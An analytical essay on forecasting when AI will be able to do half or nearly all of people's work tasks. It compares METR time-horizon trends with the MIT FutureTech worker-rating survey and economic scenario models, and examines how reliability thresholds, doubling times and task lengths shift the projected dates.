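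Tadepalli counts hours when estimating the share of AI research that AI can do, so a 10-hour task has ten times the weight of a one-hour task. Among the 96 METR tasks in the calculation, all of them timed with human professionals, three quarters were shorter than 1.3 hours. Yet 74% of the hours were in tasks longer than 4 hours. Above that length, Tadepalli fits a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of the horizon H brings the same fraction of the remaining hours within reach:

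share of hours out of reach = 0.74 × (H / 4)^(−1.31)

With this exponent, the fraction is about 60%. At a horizon of 12 hours, 18% of the hours would still be out of reach, compared with 71% using the survey's task lengths. Much of that gap exists because no timed METR task took longer than 18.5 hours, while some tasks in the survey would take more than a week. Tadepalli's alternative exponents, based on other data and another starting length, give fractions from 30% to 73%, so the 60% is unreliable.

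METR also chose its tasks to measure AI systems, not to represent anyone's job. Its Time Horizon 1.1 release raised the number of tasks lasting 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. This improves measurement of the newest systems, but it also increases the share of the benchmark's hours in long tasks, with no change in how researchers or programmers spend their time. The lengths of benchmark tasks are therefore a poor guide to how much of people's work consists of long tasks.

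Both calculations assume that people do every task equally often. But the total time a task takes is its length multiplied by how often people do it. A quick reply that someone writes thirty times a day can take more of the year than a report that takes a week. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated both quantities for 876 U.S. occupations in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*. They took the frequencies from O*NET, the U.S. Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. To estimate the lengths, they had a language model compare pairs of tasks and judge which takes longer to do once. They then solved for times that matched the resulting ranking as closely as possible and added up to a 7-hour day.

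Weighting tasks by the time they take changes how much of each occupation counts as exposed to AI, meaning that a language model could substantially cut the time needed. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks are exposed but only 16% of working time, because writing treatment plans and keeping records takes up little of the day. For actuaries, exposure rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of working time, because exposed tasks such as analyzing statistics and calculating premiums fill most of their hours. Of the 25 occupations most exposed by task count, 11 dropped off the list when exposure was measured by time, and nine of those were clerical or customer service jobs.

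The exact percentages should be treated with caution because they rest on estimated task lengths. When 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations ranked their own tasks by length, each occupation's combined ranking correlated only moderately with the estimated one (0.50 to 0.66). But individual workers agreed with the combined ranking about as well, so the method may rank tasks nearly as well as a single worker would.

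The example of the actuaries shows that counting hours instead of tasks doesn't always lower the share. It does in the calculation from horizons, which assumes AI can do short tasks first. If an occupation's longest tasks suit AI, as statistical analysis may, the share of hours AI can do may be higher than the share of tasks. Hours are still the better unit for a forecast about labor, because the number of tasks in a job depends partly on how finely the person listing them divided the work.

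Economists often use a third unit, money. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) weights each task by its share of spending, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a receptionist's. It also distinguishes a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, such as reviewing one contract. In the paper's model, AI takes over instance by instance, so it can do half the instances of a task. METR's success rates and the survey's lengths describe instances, while lists such as O*NET describe tasks, so a forecaster who converts between them needs to know how often each task comes up.

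### What counts as all the work

The share also depends on which tasks are counted. The survey covers only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which were 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, or 63%. If AI could do 90% of these tasks and none of the others, it could do 56% of all tasks. Even 56% is on the high side, because most of the eligible tasks are only partly text-based, and the survey tested only the part that an AI can answer in writing.

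The date also depends on whether the share is of text-based tasks or of all O*NET tasks. Half of the text-based tasks take 2.75 hours or less. Covering half of *all* O*NET tasks means covering 80% of the text-based ones, which requires a horizon of 10 to 12 hours. That is about two more doublings, or roughly six months at one doubling every 89 days and 13 months at one every 196.5 days. A system that can only produce text can't do 90% of all O*NET tasks, however long its horizon. A forecast of that share also needs assumptions about robots or other tools.

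The limit depends on the definition used. According to Ho, people can do about 35% of tasks in the U.S. economy remotely, by some measures. AI that could do 90% of those tasks could do about 32% of all tasks. Software tasks alone make up a smaller share.

Two different numbers can describe the same scenario. In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. They define cognitive work as the work done in management, professional, sales and office occupations. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts the figure for the same scenario at nearly a third of the economy's work. The two figures are consistent if cognitive work makes up roughly two thirds of all work. Both also account for adoption, so neither measures the share of work AI can do.

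The share of work AI can do can be easier to estimate for a narrow field. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic divided its own research on AI models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. This avoids inferring a share from task lengths. But Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or reuse the list. The result also applies only to one company's research.

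### From tasks to whole jobs

A job consists of many tasks, and AI may be able to do most of them without being able to do the job. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls the tasks that AI must take over before a job needs no human its core tasks. Suppose AI can do a fraction β of all tasks, and each core task is an independent draw from them. A job with τ core tasks is then fully automated with probability:

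β^τ

If AI can do 90% of tasks, it can do every core task in 35% of jobs with ten core tasks and in 12% of jobs with twenty. If it can do half of all tasks, it can do every core task in only about one in a thousand ten-task jobs. To do every core task in half of the ten-task jobs, AI must be able to do 93% of tasks. Given the task lengths in the survey, that requires a horizon of around 30 hours, about three and a half doublings beyond the 2.75 hours needed for half of the tasks.

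The tasks in a real job aren't independent. A statistician's tasks have more in common with each other than with a nurse's, so AI will probably be able to do nearly everything in some jobs while others keep several tasks it can't do. At the extreme, if all the tasks that AI can't do belonged to a tenth of the jobs, AI could do every task in the other 90% of jobs, not 35%. The formula is therefore most useful as a warning against reading "90% of tasks" as "90% of jobs". It also leaves out the possibility that employers will redesign a job AI can mostly do around the tasks that remain.

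### Splitting long tasks

The length of a task depends on where one task stops and the next begins. METR would count solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The workers in the MIT survey had no such rule, so some of their 25-hour tasks may consist of pieces that an AI with a much shorter horizon could do one at a time.

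A METR study of experienced open-source developers, whose task times Tadepalli also analyzed, shows how much splitting work into smaller tasks can matter. METR asked the developers to submit issues that would take no more than two hours and to split anything longer. Only 32% of the hours went to issues that took more than four hours, compared with 74% for METR's timed tasks. The two sets of work also differ in kind, so splitting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the developers cut a large amount of real work into pieces that an AI with a horizon of a few hours might attempt.

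Ho rejects as absurd the argument that an AI able to do every one-second task could run the whole economy if work were split finely enough. Each piece depends on what happened in the others, and when the result is wrong, someone has to work out which piece caused it.

On the success curve, an AI with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would complete a 24-hour task about 35% of the time and a 3-hour task about 77% of the time. Splitting the 24-hour task into eight 3-hour pieces without checking them would lower the chance of success from about 35% to 12%, if the pieces failed independently. Splitting helps when a person or a program can check each piece and have the failures redone, but the splitting, checking and joining are tasks too. If people do them, a forecaster should subtract those hours from the share within AI's reach.

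### Length as a measure of difficulty

This section has so far treated task length as the only thing that determines what AI can do. Longer software tasks are harder for AI on average, but length is a much weaker guide to difficulty across different kinds of work. METR expects time horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Ho relays an extreme example from Tamay Besiroglu. If researchers had measured time horizons on chess, they would have credited AI systems of the early 1990s with horizons of hours or days, even though those systems could do almost nothing else.

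Task length alone does not explain the differences in AI's success rates in the survey. Legal tasks took 10.1 hours on average, compared with 20.2 hours for computer and mathematical tasks, yet AI produced acceptable work on 50% of the legal tasks and 56% of the computer and mathematical ones.

Another mismatch is that METR timed people who were new to the task, while the survey's lengths come from people with experience in the occupation. On METR's own software issues, newcomers were 5 to 18 times slower. If the same were true of office work, a task that takes an experienced worker 2.75 hours would take 14 to 50 hours on METR's scale, and every date would be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings later. The survey's tasks probably need a smaller correction, because the researchers had GPT-5 write each one to be self-contained, with the necessary facts in the prompt. Ordinary office work may need the full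 correction, because it depends on past conversations and unwritten preferences.

### The combined formula

Despite these problems, it is worth putting the pieces together, because the result shows how reliability and pace interact. Let L be the task length below which the chosen share of tasks lies. AI has that share within reach at reliability p once its horizon at p equals L. The wait until then is:

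W = D × [log2(L / H_50) + logit(p) / b]

D is the doubling time and H_50 is the 50% horizon at the start. The first term in the brackets is the number of doublings needed to reach the task length at 50% reliability. The second is the number of extra doublings needed for a stricter threshold, where b is the drop in the log-odds of success each time task length doubles. The 50% horizon is usually five times the 80% horizon, which implies a b of 0.60.

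For example, 90% of the survey's tasks take 25 hours or less. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 25 hours takes 1.06 doublings. Requiring 99% reliability adds another 7.66 doublings (4.60 / 0.60), for a total of 8.72. At one doubling every 131 days, that takes 1,142 days. Counting from Opus 4.6's release in February 2026, the date is March 2029.

The table does the same for half and for 90% of the tasks. It uses the doubling times METR found for systems released since 2024, since 2023 and since 2019. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because it combines success rates on software tasks with the lengths of other kinds of work. Nobody has shown that AI's success on a legal memo or a lesson plan follows the curve for software.

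| Share of tasks | Reliability | Doublings needed | 89 days | 131 days | 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (up to 2.75 hours) | 50% | none | already met | already met | already met |
| 50% | 80% | 0.2 | February 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.5 | June 2026 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| 50% | 99% | 5.5 | June 2027 | February 2028 | February 2029 |
| 90% (up to 25 hours) | 50% | 1.1 | May 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
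| 90% | 80% | 3.4 | December 2026 | April 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.7 | April 2027 | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| 90% | 99% | 8.7 | March 2028 | March 2029 | October 2030 |

The starting horizon is long enough for only the first row. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, just short of the 2.75 hours in the second row. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had passed that length, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This supports the table's dates for software tasks of 2.75 hours, but it doesn't show that AI can do half of all text-based office tasks four times out of five.

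### Why the two choices multiply

The formula multiplies everything in the brackets by the doubling time, including the doublings that a stricter threshold adds. Raising the threshold from 80% to 99% reliability always adds 5.3 doublings. That delays the date by 16 months at the fastest pace, 23 months at the middle one and almost three years at the slowest.

The choice of pace also matters more when the reliability requirement is higher. Going from the fastest pace to the slowest delays the date for 90% of the tasks by 12 months at 80% reliability and by 31 months at 99%. If the delays from slower pace and higher reliability simply added up, a forecaster who assumed the slowest pace and required 99% reliability would get March 2029. The date in the table is October 2030, 19 months later. Two people who differ slightly on both pace and reliability can therefore arrive at dates much further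 apart than either difference alone would suggest.

The date here also depends more on how often AI is allowed to fail than on whether it must do half or nearly all text-based tasks. Going from half the tasks to 90% of them takes 3.2 doublings, fewer than going from 80% to 99% reliability. In every column, AI reaches 90% of the tasks at 80% reliability before it reaches half of them at 99%.

The dates are later if the share is measured in hours of work instead of number of tasks. Half of the hours are in tasks shorter than about 28 hours, so the dates for half the hours come less than two months after those for 90% of the tasks. To cover 90% of the hours, the horizon has to reach about 200 hours, three doublings beyond the 25 hours needed for 90% of the tasks. Those doublings add 9, 13 or 19 months, depending on the pace. At 99% reliability and the middle pace, the date for a 90% share moves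 from March 2029 to April 2030.

### How far the dates can move

The dates for 99% reliability are the least certain, because no one has measured success rates that high. If 80% horizons are four or six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than five, those dates move about one doubling earlier or later. Ord's constant-risk curve would make them about one and a half doublings earlier. For 90% of the tasks at the middle pace, this gives a range of roughly September 2028 to July 2029.

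A changing pace has a larger effect over eight or nine doublings. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches 90% of the tasks at 99% reliability in April 2028 instead of March 2029. If each later doubling takes 10% more time than the last, the date is October 2030. That is also the date in the table's slowest column, so a forecaster who expects a gradual slowdown from the middle pace can get the same date as one who extends the trend since 2019.

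The kind of work can matter as much as pace or reliability. Many office tasks involve clicking through programs, where METR's horizons are 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind those for software. If all of the survey's tasks involved this, the date when AI could do 90% of them at 80% reliability, assuming the middle pace, would move from April 2027 to between March and September 2029. But success in the MIT survey fell only slightly as tasks got longer. With a curve that flat, AI is less reliable on short tasks and more reliable on long ones than the table assumes, and a time horizon no longer separates the work AI can do from the work it can't.

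## What thousands of worker evaluations show about pace and reliability

METR's success curve comes mostly from software tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a survey by Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech, covers a much wider range of work, with 6,648 text-based tasks from O*NET. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings to answers from 41 AI models, the newest from August 2025. Mertens and colleagues published these results on July 21, 2026, after a smaller version in April.

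The title refers to two ways in which AI could take over work. In a crashing wave, AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, and better models move that drop toward longer tasks. People whose tasks take a day would see AI go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, task length matters little, and each new generation of models does somewhat better on both short and long tasks. The workers' ratings look like a rising tide, unlike METR's data, which look like a crashing wave.

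### How the workers rated the answers

GPT-5 wrote self-contained examples for each task, each about 150 words long. In one five-minute example, the task is to prepare three restaurant bills for a party of five, with different taxes on food and alcohol. In a week-long one, the task is to design a nine-month program to train future managers at a manufacturing firm, on a budget of $150,000. Every model got the same prompt and could write at most 700 words.

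The workers came from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for surveys, and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rated five models' answers to an example and estimated how long the example would take a person, usually after seeing the answers. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the answers. Workers who found an example unrealistic got a different one. The researchers discarded about a third of the data for reasons such as failed attention checks or implausible time estimates.

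The ratings ran from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would probably see the answer. Anything below 7 needed editing or a fresh start, and the study counts it as a failure. The three highest scores correspond to three quality thresholds:

| Quality threshold | Score needed | Success rate, all models | Projected success rate by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 7 | 60% | 88–97% |
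| As good as an average worker's | 8 | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 9 | 27% | 78–91% |

The projections are for the best models, and the ranges reflect differences in task length. The main results use the lowest threshold, under which a draft that needs even light editing fails, but work worse than most employees would produce can pass.

### A nearly flat success curve

For minimally sufficient work, the fitted curve across all models is:

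ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(t)

Here t is the task length in minutes. When tasks get ten times longer, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27, which lowers a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. On METR's curve, where 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons, the same increase lowers the log-odds by about 2.0, more than seven times as much.

The table compares how quickly the MIT curve falls with how quickly a METR-style curve falls for a system with a 12-hour horizon. The levels of the two curves aren't comparable, because the MIT curve averages 41 models and the METR-style curve describes a single recent system.

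| Task length | MIT curve | METR-style curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 59% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 26% |
| 167 hours | 49% | 9% |

A time horizon is of little use to a forecaster when the success curve is this flat. The MIT curve crosses 50% success at a task length of about 100 hours and 80% at about three seconds. Raising the quality threshold by one point, from minimally sufficient to average, cuts the 50% horizon from about 100 hours to less than three hours, but it lowers the success rate over the whole survey by only ten percentage points.

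The slope also varies between kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues fitted separate curves for O*NET's broad job families, such as management or legal work. In about half of them, the drop in log-odds per tenfold increase in length was between 0.14 and 0.39. In the rest, they couldn't distinguish the drop from zero.

### Why the doubling time misleads

The success rate of frontier models on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. To measure the pace, Mertens and colleagues added the model's release date to the curve, so that the log-odds of success rise by the same amount each year at every task length.

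The data support that kind of shift. Frontier models from 2025 have almost the same slope as those from 2023 and 2024 (−0.28 and −0.27) and do better on tasks of all lengths. Larger models, by contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. If developers made progress only by building bigger models, one yearly figure wouldn't describe both short and long tasks.

The same results can also be stated as a doubling time, which comes to 2.7 months. That is much shorter than METR's 131 days, or 4.3 months, and seems to show faster progress. But a doubling time depends on the slope of the curve as well as on how fast it rises:

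D = 12 × b / g

As before, D is the doubling time in months and b is the drop in log-odds per doubling of task length. The new term g is the gain in log-odds per year. If b is small, even a slight rise in the curve makes the horizon much longer. If the curve were perfectly flat, the smallest improvement would make the horizon jump from zero to infinity. This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

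A doubling therefore adds about 0.09 to the log-odds of success in the MIT data, which would raise a 50% success rate to 52%. On METR's curve it adds 0.60, which would raise the same rate to 65%.

### Both studies in log-odds per year

Measuring pace as g, the log-odds gained per year, removes this problem. Log-odds are 0.41 at a 60% success rate and 0.85 at 70%, so the MIT models gained 0.44 in a year and a quarter, or about 0.35 a year. That estimate uses rounded success rates, while the study's own fit, which uses all the ratings of frontier models, gives 0.41 a year.

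For METR, b is 0.60 and horizons double every 131 days, or 2.8 times a year, so g is about 1.7. Mertens and colleagues also refitted METR's data and got a flatter curve, with a drop of 1.08 per tenfold increase in length. At the same doubling time, that gives a g of about 0.9. The table shows how many years it takes at each pace to raise the success rate for tasks of a fixed length.

| Change in success rate | MIT, rounded (0.35 a year) | MIT, fitted (0.41) | METR, refitted (0.9) | METR, individual systems (1.7) |
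|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 3.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 80% to 90% | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 90% to 99% | 6.8 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The MIT study implies much slower progress toward reliable work than METR's, even though its doubling time is shorter. Going from 90% to 99% reliability takes six or seven years at the MIT pace and less than a year and a half at METR's.

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) describes the wave in METR's data as AI going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. If that means a rise in success rate from 10% to 90%, it takes 2.6 years at METR's pace and almost 11 years at the fitted MIT pace.

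At the pace shown by the worker evaluations, models' success rate on a 1.5-hour task, which was 70% in the third quarter of 2025, would reach 80% around the end of 2026, 90% around the end of 2028 and 99% in 2034. At METR's pace from the same starting point, it would reach 99% before the end of 2027. The two studies' dates for 80% are only about a year apart, so the choice between them matters most when forecasting work that requires very reliable AI.

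These success rates, like METR's, are averages over easy and hard tasks, so a company whose tasks are among the easy ones could get near-perfect results long before 2034.

The dates for 99% success also depend on the shape of the curve in a range with hardly any data. Mertens and colleagues found that their projections held up with a Weibull-type curve, but they warn that other shapes could give quite different dates at very high success rates. The rise from 60% to 70% in five quarters implies that going from 90% to 99% takes 8.2 years on a Weibull curve, compared with 6.8 years on the logistic curve.

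### What a stricter quality threshold costs

Quality and reliability can be compared on the same scale. Across all ratings, requiring average rather than minimally sufficient work lowers the log-odds of success by 0.42, equivalent to about a year of progress at the fitted MIT pace. Requiring work better than an average employee's lowers them by 1.40, or 3.4 years of progress.

The second delay is probably shorter in practice, because AI has improved faster at the higher thresholds. In the April data, models from 2025 beat older ones by 0.31 in log-odds at the lowest threshold, 0.39 at the middle one and 0.47 at the highest. In the projections for 2030, the gap between the lowest and highest thresholds narrows to between 0.7 and 1.2, or roughly two to three years of progress.

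Going from 80% to 99% reliability requires a gain of 3.2 in log-odds, which would take almost eight years at the same pace. For work of this kind, a forecaster's date therefore depends more on how often the AI is allowed to fail than on how good its work must be when it succeeds. Requiring both high reliability and high quality delays the date further. In the 2030 projections, even the easiest tasks reach only a 91% success rate at the highest quality threshold.

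### What changed between April and July

The April version projected that AI would complete most of the tasks 80–95% of the time by 2029. The July version projected 88–97% by 2030, so its higher range is not necessarily more optimistic.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Drop in log-odds per tenfold length | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Gain in log-odds per year | 0.37 | 0.41 |
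| Doubling time | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Time for failure rates to halve | 2.4–3.2 years | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Projection, minimally sufficient | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

One more year at the July pace would raise 80–95% to 86–97%, so the later date accounts for most of the difference. The faster pace explains some of the rest, and it is well within the April estimate's 95% interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.44 a year. At paces within that interval, going from 90% to 99% takes between 5.4 and 8.1 years.

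The doubling time fell by more than a quarter, but most of that fall does not reflect faster progress. Only about a third comes from a larger gain in log-odds per year, and the other two thirds come from the flatter curve.

The curve probably flattened because of a change in the survey. Workers saw the five models' answers in a fixed order until February 2026 and in random order after that. In the July data, the drop per tenfold increase in length is 0.36 for the fixed-order ratings and 0.24 for the random-order ones. Three quarters of the April ratings came from the fixed-order survey, but only a fifth of the July ratings did. Random order is the better method, so the flatter curve is more trustworthy.

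### Why METR's curve is so much steeper

Mertens and colleagues consider several explanations for the difference. One is that METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, which AI almost never fails. When they removed the shortest tasks and refitted the curve, the drop per tenfold increase in task length shrank only from 1.08 to 0.99.

Pooling many models does little to explain why the MIT curve is so flat, because the models in the survey weren't very far apart. A curve through the combined results of strong and weak models is flatter than the curve for each one, but allowing each model its own overall success rate barely changed the MIT slope, and curves for single models were not systematically steeper.

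Pooling systems probably matters more for METR's data, where the weakest systems manage tasks that take seconds and the strongest manage tasks that take hours. The refit's drop of 1.08 is about half the 2.0 implied by METR's curves for individual systems, most likely because the refit pools them. The real gap between the two studies is then about sevenfold, rather than the fourfold found by comparing 1.08 with 0.27. For the same reason, 1.7 log-odds a year is a better estimate of METR's pace than 0.9.

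#### Errors in the length estimates

METR timed people on many of its tasks, but the MIT workers only estimated how long theirs would take. Random errors in those estimates flatten the curve by mixing up long and short tasks. To measure this effect, Mertens and colleagues started from a curve with a drop of 1.08 and added increasingly large errors to the task lengths. The drop shrank to 0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

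The test is less conclusive than it looks, because it adds errors to lengths that already contain the workers' mistakes. If we instead assume that part of the reported spread in length is error, and use the lognormal distribution from the previous section, a median error of a factor of 2.4 would be enough to turn a drop of 1.08 into one of 0.27.

But in that case, tasks at the 90th percentile would really take only 7 times as long as those at the 10th, not 50 times. That is hard to believe, because the survey's tasks range from restaurant bills to week-long projects. If the median error were a more plausible factor of two, the true drop would be about 0.5. That is still only a quarter of METR's, so errors in task length explain part of the difference but not most of it.

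#### Software or the format of the task

Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may matter more than the field of work. The survey covers many occupations and often allows many acceptable answers, whereas METR's tasks usually have a definite right one. If the field were the main reason, computer and mathematical occupations in the survey should have a steep curve. But in the April data, their drop was 0.25 per tenfold increase in task length, slightly less than the average for all jobs.

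Comparing real work with a benchmark doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because the success rates OpenAI estimated for its coding agents come from real research tasks and resemble METR's results. In October 2026, the agents' log-odds of success were 0.46 lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones, a drop close to METR's 0.60 and about five times the MIT figure. Their success rates had also risen by 1.8 to 2.2 log-odds a year since March, slightly faster than in METR's results.

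The most convincing explanation is the difference in task format. OpenAI's and METR's agents had to carry out the work, often in many steps, and an early mistake could ruin the later ones. The models in the survey had to write up to 700 words from a prompt that already contained the facts. For example, a model asked for a nine-month training program has to describe the program, but it doesn't have to negotiate with the union or deal with a budget that turns out to be too small.

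This fits the study's theory of the slope, in which a task requires steps that depend on each other and the AI fails if it makes a fatal mistake before the last one. The faster the number of these steps grows with task length, the steeper the curve. A 700-word answer to a week-long task may not need many more dependent steps than a 700-word answer to an hour-long one, which would make the curve fairly flat.

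A forecaster should therefore use the MIT pace for written answers to well-specified questions and METR's pace for work that takes an agent many steps. Much office work combines the two, and neither study shows how to weight them.

### Doubts about the ratings

*Rising Tides*, a blog post drafted with the help of AI models, raises several objections to the April version. One is that "minimally sufficient" is too low a bar for something like a legal brief or an engineering calculation, because someone would still have to check every answer, and the checking would use up the time saved. The objection is fair for work where errors are serious, but the earlier formula for checked work showed that AI can still save time on tasks that are much quicker to check than to do.

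The post also suggests that the curve may be flat because workers got tired or became more generous when rating long tasks. This is plausible because a worker can check a restaurant bill by adding it up, but the faults in a management program might appear only after months of use. The survey can't show whether this happened, because a single worker rated all five answers to each example and nobody put the answers into practice.

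Prolific's users, many of whom do surveys for AI developers, may also have guessed that AI wrote the answers, which could have raised or lowered their ratings. Mertens and colleagues confirmed the work history of some participants, whose responses did not differ meaningfully from those of the others.

According to the post, GPT-4 selected the tasks under instructions to also consider technology likely to become available within one or two years. This would have let in some tasks that current AI couldn't do, so it probably lowered the success rates, if it affected them at all.

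Mertens and colleagues expect that random noise in the ratings did little harm. But they convert the scores to a yes-or-no outcome, and random mistakes in such an outcome pull success rates toward the middle, which flattens the curve further. Mistakes also limit how high a model can score. If workers reject 3% of flawless answers, no model can score above 97%, the top of the projected range for 2030. A survey of this kind couldn't confirm 99% reliability, and neither can METR's tasks.

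### From accepted answers to work that AI can do

Mertens and colleagues warn that the success rates don't measure the share of work that AI can do. The prompts supplied facts that workers would otherwise have to find, which can be a large part of a real task. The survey also leaves out work that requires opening files, using other software or going back and forth with people. Occupations that were hard to survey may also be harder for AI. The April sample overrepresented white-collar jobs but somewhat underrepresented jobs that require postgraduate study.

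News reports were less careful. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) took the April version to mean that AI would not replace workers en masse. The study measured whether workers would accept AI's answers, not what employers would do with them. According to the study, rapid gains in AI's abilities could still have large effects on jobs. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* reports that AI can already complete 50% to 75% of text-based tasks without edits. That is true of self-contained written answers at the lowest quality threshold, but not of the tasks as people do them at work.

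### Is the trend an upper bound?

Mertens and colleagues regard their projections as an upper bound, because limits on compute, hardware and algorithms could slow progress, but the data don't rule out faster progress than projected. The trend covers only five quarters and ends with models from August 2025, so it can't reflect any change of pace since then.

It may also understate how fast the best systems were improving. In the April version, the frontier group for the third quarter of 2025 included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but also smaller models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was half a year old. A stricter definition of frontier gave similar results in the MIT data, so the error probably isn't large.

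An acceleration would matter more. If the yearly gain in log-odds on these tasks doubled to 0.82 from the third quarter of 2025, the projected success rate on 1.5-hour tasks at the start of 2030 would be only about six percentage points higher, at almost 99% instead of 93%. But AI would reach 99% more than four years sooner, in early 2030 instead of 2034.

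## Economic models that set the share of work directly

Many economic models of AI don't use task lengths or success rates. Instead, the modeler assumes what share of work AI can affect each year and calculates the effects on output, wages and jobs. This makes forecasting much simpler, but it leaves the assumptions about pace and reliability implicit in the assumed share.

Korinek and colleagues, economists working with Anthropic, give three such paths and attach no probabilities to them. In all three, AI can affect 14% of the economy's labor tasks, weighted by pay, in mid-2026. By the start of 2030, the share reaches 20% in the modest scenario, 30% in the substantial one and 50% in the extreme one. The share cannot exceed 62.4%, the proportion of workers in cognitive occupations, because the model leaves out advances in robotics.

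Between those points, the share m follows a logistic curve:

m = 0.624 / (1 + e^(−κ × (t − t_half)))

Here t is the date, t_half is the date when half of all cognitive work is within reach, and κ is the steepness. The shares in mid-2026 and 2030, three and a half years apart, determine κ:

κ = (1 / 3.5) × ln[(0.624 − 0.14) / 0.14 × m_2030 / (0.624 − m_2030)]

In the substantial scenario, the expression in square brackets is 3.46 × 0.93, or 3.20. Its logarithm is 1.16, so κ is 0.33. AI can then do half of cognitive work ln(3.46) / 0.33, or about 3.7, years after mid-2026. The table gives the results for all three scenarios.

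| Scenario | κ | Cognitive work within reach at the start of 2030 | Half within reach | 90% within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.14 | 32% | 2035 | 2051 |
| Substantial | 0.33 | 48% | early 2030 | late 2036 |
| Extreme | 0.75 | 80% | early 2028 | early 2031 |

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, so the later dates only extend their curves.

On a logistic curve, the log-odds of the share rise by the same amount, κ, every year, which allows a rough comparison with the measured paces. Going from half of cognitive work to 90% takes almost three years in the extreme scenario and more than six and a half in the substantial one. In the earlier table based on task lengths, going from half of text-based tasks to 90% took 14 months at a doubling time of 131 days. At the pace of the worker evaluations in the MIT survey, raising a success rate from 50% to 90% takes more than five years.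 The extreme scenario is slower than an extrapolation from software tasks but faster than the worker evaluations suggest.

### What the starting share measures

The 14% is based on current use of Claude. Anthropic's researchers scored each occupation by the share of its working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude significantly. They gave half weight to tasks where Claude only assisted, and they counted tasks for which it was rarely used as zero. The average was 22% in cognitive occupations and 1% in the others. For 2030, however, Korinek and colleagues chose shares from a range of ratings of what AI could do.

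If AI could already do tasks for which few people used Claude, the share within reach in mid-2026 was higher than 14%, and some of the growth the scenarios show had already happened. Starting at 20% would slow the pace, cutting κ in the substantial scenario from 0.33 to 0.19. But the date when AI can do half of cognitive work would move by only two months, because the share assumed for 2030 largely determines it.

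### From work within reach to GDP

To estimate output from AI's abilities, Korinek and colleagues multiply the share of work within AI's reach by adoption, which is the fraction of the time that people use AI for a task it can affect. They start adoption at 10% in mid-2026. In late 2025, 18% of U.S. firms used AI, but they used it for few of their tasks.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
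|---|---|---|---|
| Labor tasks within reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Labor tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Portion of those that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
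| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In each scenario, adoption grows by a larger factor than the share of tasks within AI's reach. In the substantial scenario, the share roughly doubles and adoption quadruples. The two affect the economy only through their product, so 50% of tasks within reach with 24% adoption would have the same effects as 30% within reach with 40% adoption. We therefore can't infer how much work AI can do from figures on GDP and employment.

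The effect on total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, is approximately:

productivity gain ≈ labor's share of income × share within reach × adoption × gain per task

For the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%, where 0.45 is the natural logarithm of a 57% gain. GDP rises by more than that because AI makes capital more valuable, so firms add more of it. The amount they add depends on how easily the economy can supply it. In the extreme scenario, the same assumed share of work gives a GDP gain of anywhere from 21%, if new capital is hard to obtain, to 43%, if it is available without limit at the usual return.

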